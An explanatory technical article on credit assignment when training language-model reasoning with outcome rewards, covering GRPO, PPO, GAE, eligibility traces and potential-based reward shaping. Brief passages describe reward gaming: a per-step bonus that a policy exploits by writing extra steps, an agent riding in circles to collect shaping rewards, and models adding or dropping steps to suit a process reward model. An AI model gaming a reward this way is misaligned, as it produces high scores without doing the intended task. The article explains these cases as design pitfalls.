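# Bias and variance when the reward for a final answer is spread over a language model's reasoning steps

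## How one verdict on the final answer trains every token

Credit assignment, in reinforcement learning, is the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a result. It arises when a language model learns to reason by trial and error. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, for example, and a program checks only the final answer against the known one. Training then makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in right solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. A solution may run to thousands of tokens, but few of them decided the outcome. Many researchers have tried to divide the single verdict among the steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026.

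Methods that divide the final verdict among reasoning steps usually aim to reduce variance, but they often introduce bias. Variance is how much the training update varies from sample to sample, and averaging over more samples reduces it. Bias is an error in the average update, so it remains even with more samples.

### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, actions and rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token appended, so only the choice of token is random. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. A completion is one full solution sampled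 from the policy. The reward is 0 at every token except the last, where the model receives an outcome reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The return at a given token is the sum of the rewards still to come. With only an outcome reward and no discount for delay, every token in a completion has the same return, which is the final 0 or 1. The value of a partial solution is the expected return if the policy continues from there, which here is its chance of ending with the right answer. The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it. If the policy would succeed 60% of the time from the current text but 45% of the time after one more token, that token has an advantage of −0.15.

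Training tries to raise J, the average chance of success over all prompts. The policy gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters should move to do so:

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives token aₜ after text sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that makes this token more likely. The formula multiplies that change by the token's advantage A, sums the results over the tokens of a completion, and averages over completions. Nobody knows the true advantages, so every practical method estimates them. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the number that multiplies a token's log-probability gradient the token's credit. Most of the methods that follow differ only in how they compute this number.

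The oldest choice, an algorithm called REINFORCE, uses the return itself as the credit. Its average update is exactly right, but it is very noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a reference level, the baseline, from the return. A baseline may depend on the text so far but not on the token the policy samples next. Under that condition it leaves the average update unchanged, because it contributes

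Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The first equality holds because π ∇ log π equals ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Subtracting a baseline still helps, as a small example shows. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a single parameter sets the log-odds between them. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.2 when the first token is sampled and −0.8 when the second is, which averages to zero under the policy. If both tokens lead to a correct answer and earn a reward of 1, the choice doesn't matter, so the true gradient is zero. Each update is still +0.2 or −0.8 without a baseline, but subtracting a baseline of 1 makes every update zero.

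### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a value model (also called a critic), a second trained network that predicts the value at each token. It computes the advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), in which a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards versus predicted values. To limit each update, PPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to a narrow interval around 1, so that pushing the ratio further outside the interval does not improve the training objective (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

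The value model takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of completions for the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each completion's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supports this substitution with a proof that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to a policy-gradient method that has access to the true value function.

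A model generates a group of four responses to the prompt "What is 15% of 80, plus 7?" The right answer is 19. The responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Completion | Outcome reward | Reward minus mean | Credit of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15% of 80 is 12. 12 + 7 = 19." | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "15% of 80 is 12. 12 + 7 = 18." | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
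| "15% of 80 is 120. 120 + 7 = 127." | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "15% of 80 is 14. No, it is 12. 12 + 7 = 19." | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The first two completions both open with "15% of 80 is 12". The tokens in that sentence get a credit of +1 in one completion and −1 in the other, although the step is equally good in both. The false start in the fourth completion gets +1. More generally, with an outcome reward and no discounting, GRPO's advantage does not depend on the token's position. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* and call it a credit assignment failure.

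Punishing a good step because the final answer is wrong adds variance to the gradient estimate but not bias, so the error averages out over enough samples. Suppose the policy solves this prompt half the time overall, and 80% of the time once it has written "15% of 80 is 12". With a baseline of 0.5 and no division by the standard deviation, the average credit of that opening is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, exactly its true advantage. For a later step, the average credit also includes any lead or deficit from earlier steps, but that part doesn't depend on the token now being chosen, so it cancels just as a baseline does.

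### Small distortions in GRPO

A completion's own reward enters the group mean, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action, but this does little harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other completions, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In the example, the three completions other than the first have an average reward of 1/3. Subtracting that from the first completion's reward of 1 gives 2/3, and three quarters of 2/3 is the 0.5 in the table. The average update keeps the right direction but is slightly too small, which a slightly higher learning rate corrects.

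Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. When k of G completions are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest for an even split and small when nearly all completions are correct or nearly all are wrong. With one success in eight, division raises the successful completion's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore gain weight relative to medium ones. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that for large groups, training with this division maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the success probability on each prompt. Without the division, it maximizes the average of p. A small gain in success on a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a prompt it solves half the time. On Big-Math,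 a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of gradient weight on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

When all completions in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. If the policy solves a prompt one time in twenty, about 66% of groups of eight completions will be all wrong. Across Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with zero advantages at 44%.

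The original GRPO formula also divides each completion's contribution by its length. A wrong solution of 1,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong solution of 100 tokens receives, which favours long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original formula and with Dr. GRPO, a version that omits both divisions. Under Dr. GRPO, solution length stopped growing out of proportion to the reward, and incorrect answers became much shorter. They also found the length division in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, although the published algorithm does not include it. All of these runs gave equal credit to every token within a completion, so uniform credit can still teach a model unwanted habits.

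### Two meanings of "bias"

Papers on this subject use "bias" for two different faults. The first is a fault in the estimator, where the reward is correct but the computed updates don't average to the true gradient. This can happen when a method uses a value model's predictions in place of rewards not yet observed (bootstrapping) and the model overrates a certain kind of half-finished solution. A better value model would fix this.

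The other error is in the reward itself. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 to the reward for every step that a checker approves. Even if an algorithm follows the exact gradient of this new total, it can produce a policy that generates approved steps for as long as possible, because that policy now scores highest. More samples or a better estimator won't help, because the objective is wrong. Only potential-based shaping, a particular form of step reward, is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

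GRPO's division by the standard deviation is closer to the second fault, though mild. On any single prompt, arcsin √p rises whenever p rises, so the division doesn't change the best policy for that prompt. It matters when a model has to give up accuracy on some prompts to gain it on others.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" more narrowly still, for the error in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. For a prompt with a 10% success rate and groups of four, the average baseline among these mixed groups is about 0.29 rather than the true 0.10, so correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit there. The error averages to zero over all groups, including the unanimous ones, as the paper notes. This bias is therefore compatible with the finding that the group-mean baseline leaves the direction of the average gradient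 unchanged.

### Why length makes credit harder to assign

According to Zhang, recent models typically use about 500 tokens on a grade-school word problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more on hard competition mathematics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME, an American competition. Agents that browse the web or repair software routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens per task. In early 2024, *DeepSeekMath* capped its solutions at 1,024 tokens.

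Over a completion, the value moves from the prompt's success probability p to the final reward of 0 or 1, and each token's advantage is the change in value at that token. Under the policy's own sampling, these changes have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Because this limit is the same for any length, the typical (root-mean-square) advantage is at most about 0.022 in a solution of 500 tokens and about 0.003 in one of 23,000. The credit each token receives, however, stays near ±0.5 when p is one half. The number of samples needed to distinguish a typical token's effect from the noise therefore grows in proportion to the length of the solution.

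Real solutions are less even than this. A few tokens have most of the effect, so they are worth finding, and they can be almost anywhere. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model marked the first mistake in failed solutions, which often had hundreds of steps. More than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step. The steps before the mistake were sound but still received the full penalty. Failed attempts also tend to be longer than successful ones, by 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on average in earlier studies the paper cites. On a set of olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of groups contained no correct solution at the start of training, so an outcome reward gave no signal for those groups.

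### Ways of dividing the verdict

Schemes that reward intermediate steps or tokens are called dense. Many of them rely on a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. Its training labels come either from people who mark each step as right or wrong, or from a program that samples several continuations from each step and counts how many reach the correct answer. The program's labels are cheaper, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that they are often worse.

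The main ways of dividing the verdict differ in where they get their extra information:

- PPO relies on a value model's predictions, weighted by λ.
- GRPO-λ and S-trace use eligibility traces, decaying records of past tokens, and need no value model.
- Sampled continuations measure the value of a partial solution directly, at a price: in the main setting of Singh and colleagues they took 91% of all generated tokens.
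- PRM-based training turns step scores into credit, either by adding them up or by keeping the lowest, and some models have responded by adding or dropping steps.
- Probability-based weighting gives more credit to some tokens than to others according to the probabilities that the policy itself assigned to them.

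## Lambda-returns, eligibility traces and the bias of bootstrapping

If a value model's prediction falls sharply across one step, training can penalize that step without penalizing the sound steps around it. But if the predictions are wrong, training penalizes the wrong steps. Most of the theory for balancing this risk against the noise in the final answer's reward comes from work on games, robots and simple random processes, and is much older than reasoning models.

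### The TD error

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates bootstrapping with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 75% chance. The conventional way to learn is to wait for Saturday and compare both forecasts with the weather. A temporal-difference (TD) method uses Tuesday's forecast in place of Saturday's weather, so it can raise its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast comes in.

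The TD error measures the change. For the action at step t it is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward for the action, V is the predicted value, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on delayed rewards. The value of a finished solution is 0, because no reward remains to be collected. Language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, so that long completions do not lose out to short ones, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains. With an outcome reward, the TD error is then the change in the predicted chance of success. At the last step it is the actual result, 0 or 1, minus the last prediction.

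Take a solution with three steps. The policy's true chance of success is 0.5 before step 1, 0.8 before step 2 and 0.2 before step 3. Step 2 is a mistake, but step 3 happens to land on the right answer and earns a reward of 1. If the value model predicts all three values correctly, the TD errors are:

- step 1: 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3
- step 2: 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6
- step 3: 1 − 0.2 = +0.8

These numbers match what each step did. The final reward, by contrast, makes all three look good.

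Sutton uses a similar case to show why a prediction can be a better training target than the outcome. A player reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game, moves from there into a position that loses 90% of the time, and wins anyway. A method that learns only from outcomes gives the unfamiliar position a high value. A TD method gives it a low value because it led to a bad position, and treats the win as luck. The TD value is wrong, however, if the bad position always leads to a win when the player arrives from the unfamiliar one. A value model for text can make the same error if it gives two partial solutions the same prediction because they look alike, even though one succeeds far more often.

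### From n-step returns to GAE

A TD error looks one step ahead before it relies on a prediction. The n-step return waits for n rewards first:

Gₜ(n) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

Subtracting V(sₜ) turns it into an estimate of the advantage, which is also a sum of TD errors:

Gₜ(n) − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₜ₊ₙ₋₁

The two sides are equal because every prediction between the first and the last appears on the right once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels.

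Larger n means more observed reward and less prediction. The λ-return avoids a choice of n by averaging over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step:

Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ) [Gₜ(1) + λGₜ(2) + λ²Gₜ(3) + …]

The factor (1 − λ) makes the weights add up to 1. In a solution with D steps left, no return can span more than D steps, so the full observed return gets the remaining weight, λᴰ⁻¹. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives this finite version.

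Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is the λ-return minus the predicted value. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derive a much simpler form of it:

Âₜ = Gₜ(λ) − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This follows from adding up the weights of the n-step estimates that contain a given TD error. The error l steps ahead is part of every estimate with n greater than l. The weights of those estimates are (1 − λ)λˡ, (1 − λ)λˡ⁺¹ and so on, which add up to λˡ. The sum is the same in a finite solution because the last estimate gets the leftover weight.

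At λ = 0, the estimate is just the immediate TD error. At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate is the observed return minus V(sₜ). GRPO also uses the observed return, but subtracts the group's mean reward instead of V(sₜ). Since Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁, programs compute all the advantages in one pass from the end of the solution to the beginning.

Both γ and λ reduce the influence of later steps, but a γ below 1 biases the update even when the value model is perfect, because it changes the quantity the model predicts. A λ below 1 biases the update only when the value model is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues suggest this is why their best values of λ were lower than their best values of γ. They also interpret GAE as a kind of reward shaping, with the value model's predictions as the potential function.

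### Passing errors back through a trace

The GAE formula works forward from each action, summing the TD errors that come after it. The same update can also be written backward, with each new TD error applied to the actions that came before it.

Write gₜ for ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). The forward form of the update for one completion is

Σₜ gₜ (δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …)

Multiplied out, this contains one term for every pair of steps in which step k is the same as step t or later. The term is (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ gₜ δₜ₍ₖ₎, where δₜ₍ₖ₎ stands for the TD error at step k. Grouping the terms by k instead of by t gives

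Σₖ δₖ zₖ, with zₖ = gₖ + γλgₖ₋₁ + (γλ)²gₖ₋₂ + …

The two forms are equal because they add the same terms in a different order. The vector zₖ is the eligibility trace. Each step multiplies the old trace by γλ and adds the new gradient, so zₖ = γλzₖ₋₁ + gₖ, and there is no need to store individual past steps. The proof assumes that the policy and the value model stay fixed during the completion. If the parameters change at every step, the gradients and predictions change too, and the two forms agree only approximately.

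In the backward form of the three-step example, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, step 1 contributes +0.3 to its own total. Step 2 contributes −0.6 to its own total and −0.3 to step 1's. Step 3 contributes +0.8 to its own total, +0.4 to step 2's and +0.2 to step 1's. The totals are +0.2 for step 1, −0.2 for step 2 and +0.8 for step 3, the same as in the forward formula.

Sutton derived the backward form for learning predictions. His update uses the gradient of each prediction where the policy update uses the gradient of the log-probability. The derivation starts from the fact that the difference between the final outcome and a prediction equals the sum of the later changes in prediction. At λ = 1, the method makes the same total change as ordinary supervised learning on the outcomes, but it can compute that change step by step as the sequence unfolds. For sequences of up to M steps, it often needs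 only 1/M of the memory and speed that supervised learning requires. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* call the trace a "short-term, fading memory" and recommend the forward view for theory and the backward view for computation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* (Satinder Singh and Sutton, 1996) compared two ways of treating a state that recurs. An accumulating trace adds 1 to what remains of the old trace, while a replacing trace resets to 1. The choice matters in a maze or a game where the same position can come up again. In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token, so it never recurs within a completion.

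Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, studied traces on the policy's parameters, while earlier theory had mostly covered traces for value predictions. According to the abstract of their 2000 journal version, the trace lets the policy follow the gradient of the actual return instead of the value model's estimate of it. The policy learned fairly well even with a value model that was "hopelessly inaccurate" for conventional methods, and an accurate one made learning much faster. They tested this on a linear control problem and on balancing a pole. When λ is 1, the algebra above explains both findings, because the intermediate predictions cancel out of the sum and a bad value model can add noise but cannot change the average direction.

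For PPO on language models, the choice between the two forms matters little in practice. The policy finishes each completion before training on it starts, so the program already has every TD error and can use the forward formula.

### A bad step in a lucky solution

With a correct value model, GAE gives the three steps of the example these credits:

| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 (the mistake) | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
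| 0 | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | +0.41 | +0.12 | +0.80 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.80 |

The credit of step 2 is −0.6 + 0.8λ, so any λ above 0.75 rewards the mistake in this solution. The final answer was right by luck, and a higher λ gives that outcome more weight in the step's credit.

Over many samples the luck averages out. After step 2 the policy succeeds 20% of the time. The TD error at step 3 is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 when it succeeds and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 when it fails, so the average error is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The average credit of step 2 is therefore −0.6 at every λ. The standard deviation of that credit is 0.4λ, which rises from zero at λ = 0 to 0.4 at λ = 1, where step 2 gets +0.2 in a fifth of the samples and −0.8 in the rest. With a perfect value model, then, λ = 0 would be the best choice for this step.

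Now suppose the value model misses the mistake and predicts 0.9 after step 2 instead of 0.2. The TD error of step 2 becomes 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1. The TD error of step 3 becomes the reward minus 0.9, which averages 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The average credit of step 2 is therefore

0.1 − 0.7λ

At λ = 1 this is still −0.6, the correct advantage. At λ = 0.5 it is −0.25, so training discourages the mistake less than it should. Below λ = 1/7 it is positive, and training makes the mistake more likely on average. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this bias and makes the wrong result more certain.

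### When GAE is unbiased

In general, with γ = 1, the prediction k steps after an action enters that action's credit twice, once with weight λᵏ⁻¹ and once with weight −λᵏ. An overestimate of size e in that prediction therefore adds (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹e to the credit. For the mistake in step 2, k is 1 and e is 0.7, so the bias is 0.7(1 − λ). In solutions containing that mistake, step 1 also gets 0.7λ(1 − λ) of extra credit, which is largest at λ = 0.5. Raising λ reduces the total bias and spreads it over more of the earlier steps, rather than concentrating it on the step just before the bad prediction.

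Schulman and colleagues give the conditions under which GAE produces an unbiased update. At λ = 1, the update is unbiased whatever the value model predicts, because the only prediction left is V(sₜ), which acts as a baseline. At any lower λ, it is unbiased if the predicted values are right and generally biased otherwise. But an error introduces no bias if it adds the same amount to the credit of every token the policy might choose at a given point, because that amount cancels as a baseline does.

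A constant overestimate is not quite such a case, because the value of a finished solution is fixed at 0. If the value model rates every unfinished solution too high by c, the λ-return for an action with D steps still to go, counting its own, is too high by c(1 − λᴰ⁻¹), which is zero for an action that ends the solution. When λ is below 1, overestimation therefore favours tokens that delay the end, and underestimation favours tokens that bring it closer.

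The guarantee at λ = 1 also depends on what information the value model receives and when. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before they update the value model on the new data. If the update came first, the value model could fit the sampled results so closely that every TD error became zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Some recent value models also receive information hidden from the policy. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* notes that such a baseline is unbiased if the extra information is independent of the token the policy picks, given the text so far. The known answer to a mathematics problem meets this condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything.

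The value model can be trained with a separate λ. Its targets may be the observed returns (λ = 1) or λ-returns that contain its own earlier predictions. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) keeps λ = 1 for the value model's targets and lowers it only for the policy. The final results then still correct the value model's predictions, even when they have little direct influence on the credit given to early tokens.

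### Why the best λ depends on the value model's accuracy

The three-step example is simple enough to solve for the best λ. If the value model overestimates the state after step 2 by e, the credit of step 2 has a bias of e(1 − λ) and a standard deviation of 0.4λ. Averaged over N samples, its expected squared error is

e²(1 − λ)² + 0.16λ²/N

which is smallest at λ = e²/(e² + 0.16/N):

| Overestimate e | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
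|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.997 |

λ should be higher when the value model is worse or when there are more samples, since more samples reduce the noise but not the bias. A value model that overrates one kind of half-finished argument will overrate it in thousands of completions, while the noise in those completions averages out. For such recurring errors, the columns on the right are the better guide, even though two completions in real training rarely share a long opening and N therefore looks close to 1.

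Low values of λ worked best in early experiments. Sutton tested a random walk over seven positions in a row. Each walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it reached an end, and the task was to predict the chance of ending on the right. The learner saw only ten walks, and Sutton repeated the experiment with 100 such sets. When the learner trained on the same ten walks until its predictions settled, the error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. The predictions with λ = 1 fitted the ten observed outcomes best, including their chance variation, and so were less accurate about the true probabilities. With a single pass through the data, the best λ was about 0.3. At λ = 0, information about the outcome moves back only one position per walk, which is too slow when each walk is used once.

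Kearns and Singh (2000), in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned this trade-off into a theorem. They consider a fixed policy whose values a program estimates in phases. In each phase the program draws n fresh trajectories from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of their k-step returns. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and Δ is the largest error in any state's value, then with probability at least 1 − η

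Δ(new) ≤ [(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)] √(3 log(k/η)/n) + γᵏ Δ(old)

The first part bounds the noise in the k observed rewards and grows with k. The second part is the old prediction error, which shrinks with k because the prediction is discounted over k steps.

The best k depends on how large the current error is. Kearns and Singh plot the bound for n = 3,000, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. At an old error of 1, one-step returns lower the bound only to 0.95, while twenty-step returns lower it to 0.76. At an old error of 0.5, one-step returns give just under 0.50, and twenty-step returns give 0.70, which is worse than before the update. It is therefore best to start with long returns and shorten them as the predictions improve. The same holds for λ, where the bound multiplies the old error by γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), which falls as λ rises. In their simulation with five states in a ring, a larger k again reduced the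 error faster at first but left a larger final error, and a decreasing schedule beat every fixed k they tried.

The theorem applies only loosely to reasoning models. The policy changes throughout training, so the values the model must predict keep changing too, and its error may never settle at a low level. The bound also covers errors in predicted values, not errors in the policy's update, and Schulman and colleagues listed the relation between the two as an open question. Finally, at γ = 1 the factor γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) equals 1 for every λ below 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction of the old error. In a solution that ends, only the final reward can correct the predictions, and its influence depends on the distance to the end.

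### Why it also depends on the length of the solution

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on simulated control tasks, and their best results usually came from λ between 0.9 and 0.99. The best range was 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over 21 runs, and 0.96 to 0.99 for a two-legged robot learning to walk, over nine runs. A four-legged robot did best at 0.96, while a robot learning to stand up did about equally well at 0.96 and 1. With λ = 0, the bias was too large for good performance.

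A walking robot receives a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for its forward speed, so a bad movement soon affects its rewards. GAE gives little weight to TD errors more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead. With γ close to 1, λ = 0.96 gives a horizon of a few dozen steps, which is long enough to capture the effect of a stumble. A reasoning model, by contrast, receives its only reward at the last token, which may be thousands of steps away.

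The weight of the final TD error in the credit of the first token is roughly λ raised to the length of the solution:

| λ | 500 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 23,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.0003 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999888 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tiny weight on the final reward does harm when the value model is imperfect, because the credit of early tokens then consists almost entirely of changes in the model's predictions, which the real result cannot correct. *VAPO* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier PPO variant that fixed λ at 0.95 for all solutions. With a perfect value model, the tiny weight would do no harm, because the predictions along the way would already contain what matters about the outcome.

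Raising λ to 1 removes this bias but makes the update noisier, and the added noise also grows with the length of the solution. Suppose the value model is right, and the gradients of different tokens are about equal in size and point in unrelated directions. The variances of all the TD errors in a solution then add up to at most 0.25, whatever its length. But each TD error is applied to its own token with weight 1 and to earlier tokens with weights λ, λ² and so on. The squares of these weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ²), so the variance of the whole update can be about 10 times as large at λ = 0.95 as at λ = 0, and about 500 times as large at λ = 0.999. At λ = 1, it can be larger by a factor of at most the number of tokens. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concludes that noise in PPO at λ = 1 grows linearly with the length of the response.

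A longer solution therefore strengthens the case against both a fixed λ below 1 and λ = 1. *VAPO* responds by letting λ depend on the length L of each completion:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The TD-error weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ). This rule sets 1/(1 − λ) equal to αL, so the horizon grows in proportion to the solution's length, L. The final TD error then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, whatever the length. With α = 0.4, this weight is about 8%, and λ is 0.995 for a solution of 500 tokens and 0.99989 for one of 23,000.

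*Best Practice Critic Optimization* compared this length-dependent rule with two fixed values of λ. Training with λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on validation problems dropped markedly. Training with λ = 1 avoided this drop but was slower. The length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 gave the best balance between learning speed and validation accuracy. The drop at λ = 0.99 is consistent with systematic errors in the value model, but comparing learning curves cannot rule out other causes.

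The length-dependent rule can bias GAE even when the value model is correct. The proof that GAE is unbiased in that case requires λ to be independent of what happens later, but here λ depends on the solution's final length. If failed solutions tend to run longer, they get a higher λ, so bad luck late in a solution affects the credit for early steps more than good luck does, and the two no longer cancel exactly. It is unclear whether this effect is large enough to matter in practice.

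*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) bootstraps once per segment of text instead of once per token. If λ = 0.99 applies once every 100 tokens, a solution of 23,000 tokens has 230 segments, and the final TD error keeps a weight of about 10% in the advantage estimate at the start of the solution. The paper proves that, for segments of equal length, the upper limit on the bias can be lower than for token-level GAE at the same λ. This does not guarantee a smaller bias in every case. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method consistently beat the baselines on average over four test sets.

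For long solutions, the useful values of λ lie in a narrow range. *Le Critique* (2026) chose λ = 0.999888 so that the first of 8,192 tokens would keep about 40% of the final reward, and found that even this small change from 1 had an effect. Several earlier studies had compared λ = 1 only with much smaller values, at which the final reward hardly reaches the early tokens, so their results are little evidence about whether moderate bootstrapping helps. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models rely on full observed returns, without bootstrapping. *Le Critique* itself used λ = 1 in its main experiments and left open how to adjust λ to the accuracy of the value model, a question Schulman and colleagues had raised in 2015.

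## Which step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A higher λ or a better value model reduces the bias of bootstrapping, but neither corrects step rewards that give a wrong solution more total reward than a right one.

Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step to the outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct solution in 4 steps then receives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, while a wrong one in 20 steps receives 0 + 2.0 = 2.0. Under the outcome reward alone, all correct solutions are equally good. With the bonus, the best policy writes as many steps as it can, and 11 extra steps add 1.1 to its reward, more than the 1 it gets for a correct answer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the same problem in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, where an agent on a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal.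 The agent learned to collect those rewards by riding in circles without reaching the goal.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form of step reward in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The proof adds up the extra rewards along one completion, with states s₀ to sₙ and the usual discount:

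[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, just as the predictions did in the sum of TD errors. If Φ is zero for every finished solution, the sum is −Φ(s₀). Here s₀ is the prompt, which the policy does not choose. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This includes the ranking among policies that a small network can represent, even if the best policy overall is not one of them.

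The original theorem concerned tasks that never end, with γ below 1, where γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. For tasks that end, Grześ showed in 2017 that a nonzero terminal potential can change the solution the learner converges to. Text generation always ends, usually with γ = 1, so the terminal condition matters.

The bonus of 0.1 per step breaks only the theorem's requirement that the potential be zero at the end. The bonus is the shaping reward for a potential of 0.1 times the number of steps written so far. If that potential drops to zero at the end, the last step's shaping reward must cancel the earlier bonuses. The 4-step solution then gets +0.1 for each of its first three steps and −0.3 for its last, and the 20-step solution gets +0.1 for each of its first nineteen steps and −1.9 for its last. The extra rewards for each solution add up to zero, so the 4-step solution again earns 1 and the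 20-step solution earns 0.

In text generation, every step reward is a difference of potentials. The state is the whole text so far, so only one sequence of steps leads to it, and Φ(s) can be the sum of the step rewards up to s. With γ = 1, step rewards leave the best policy unchanged if their total, which is Φ at the end of the text, is the same for every completion of a prompt.

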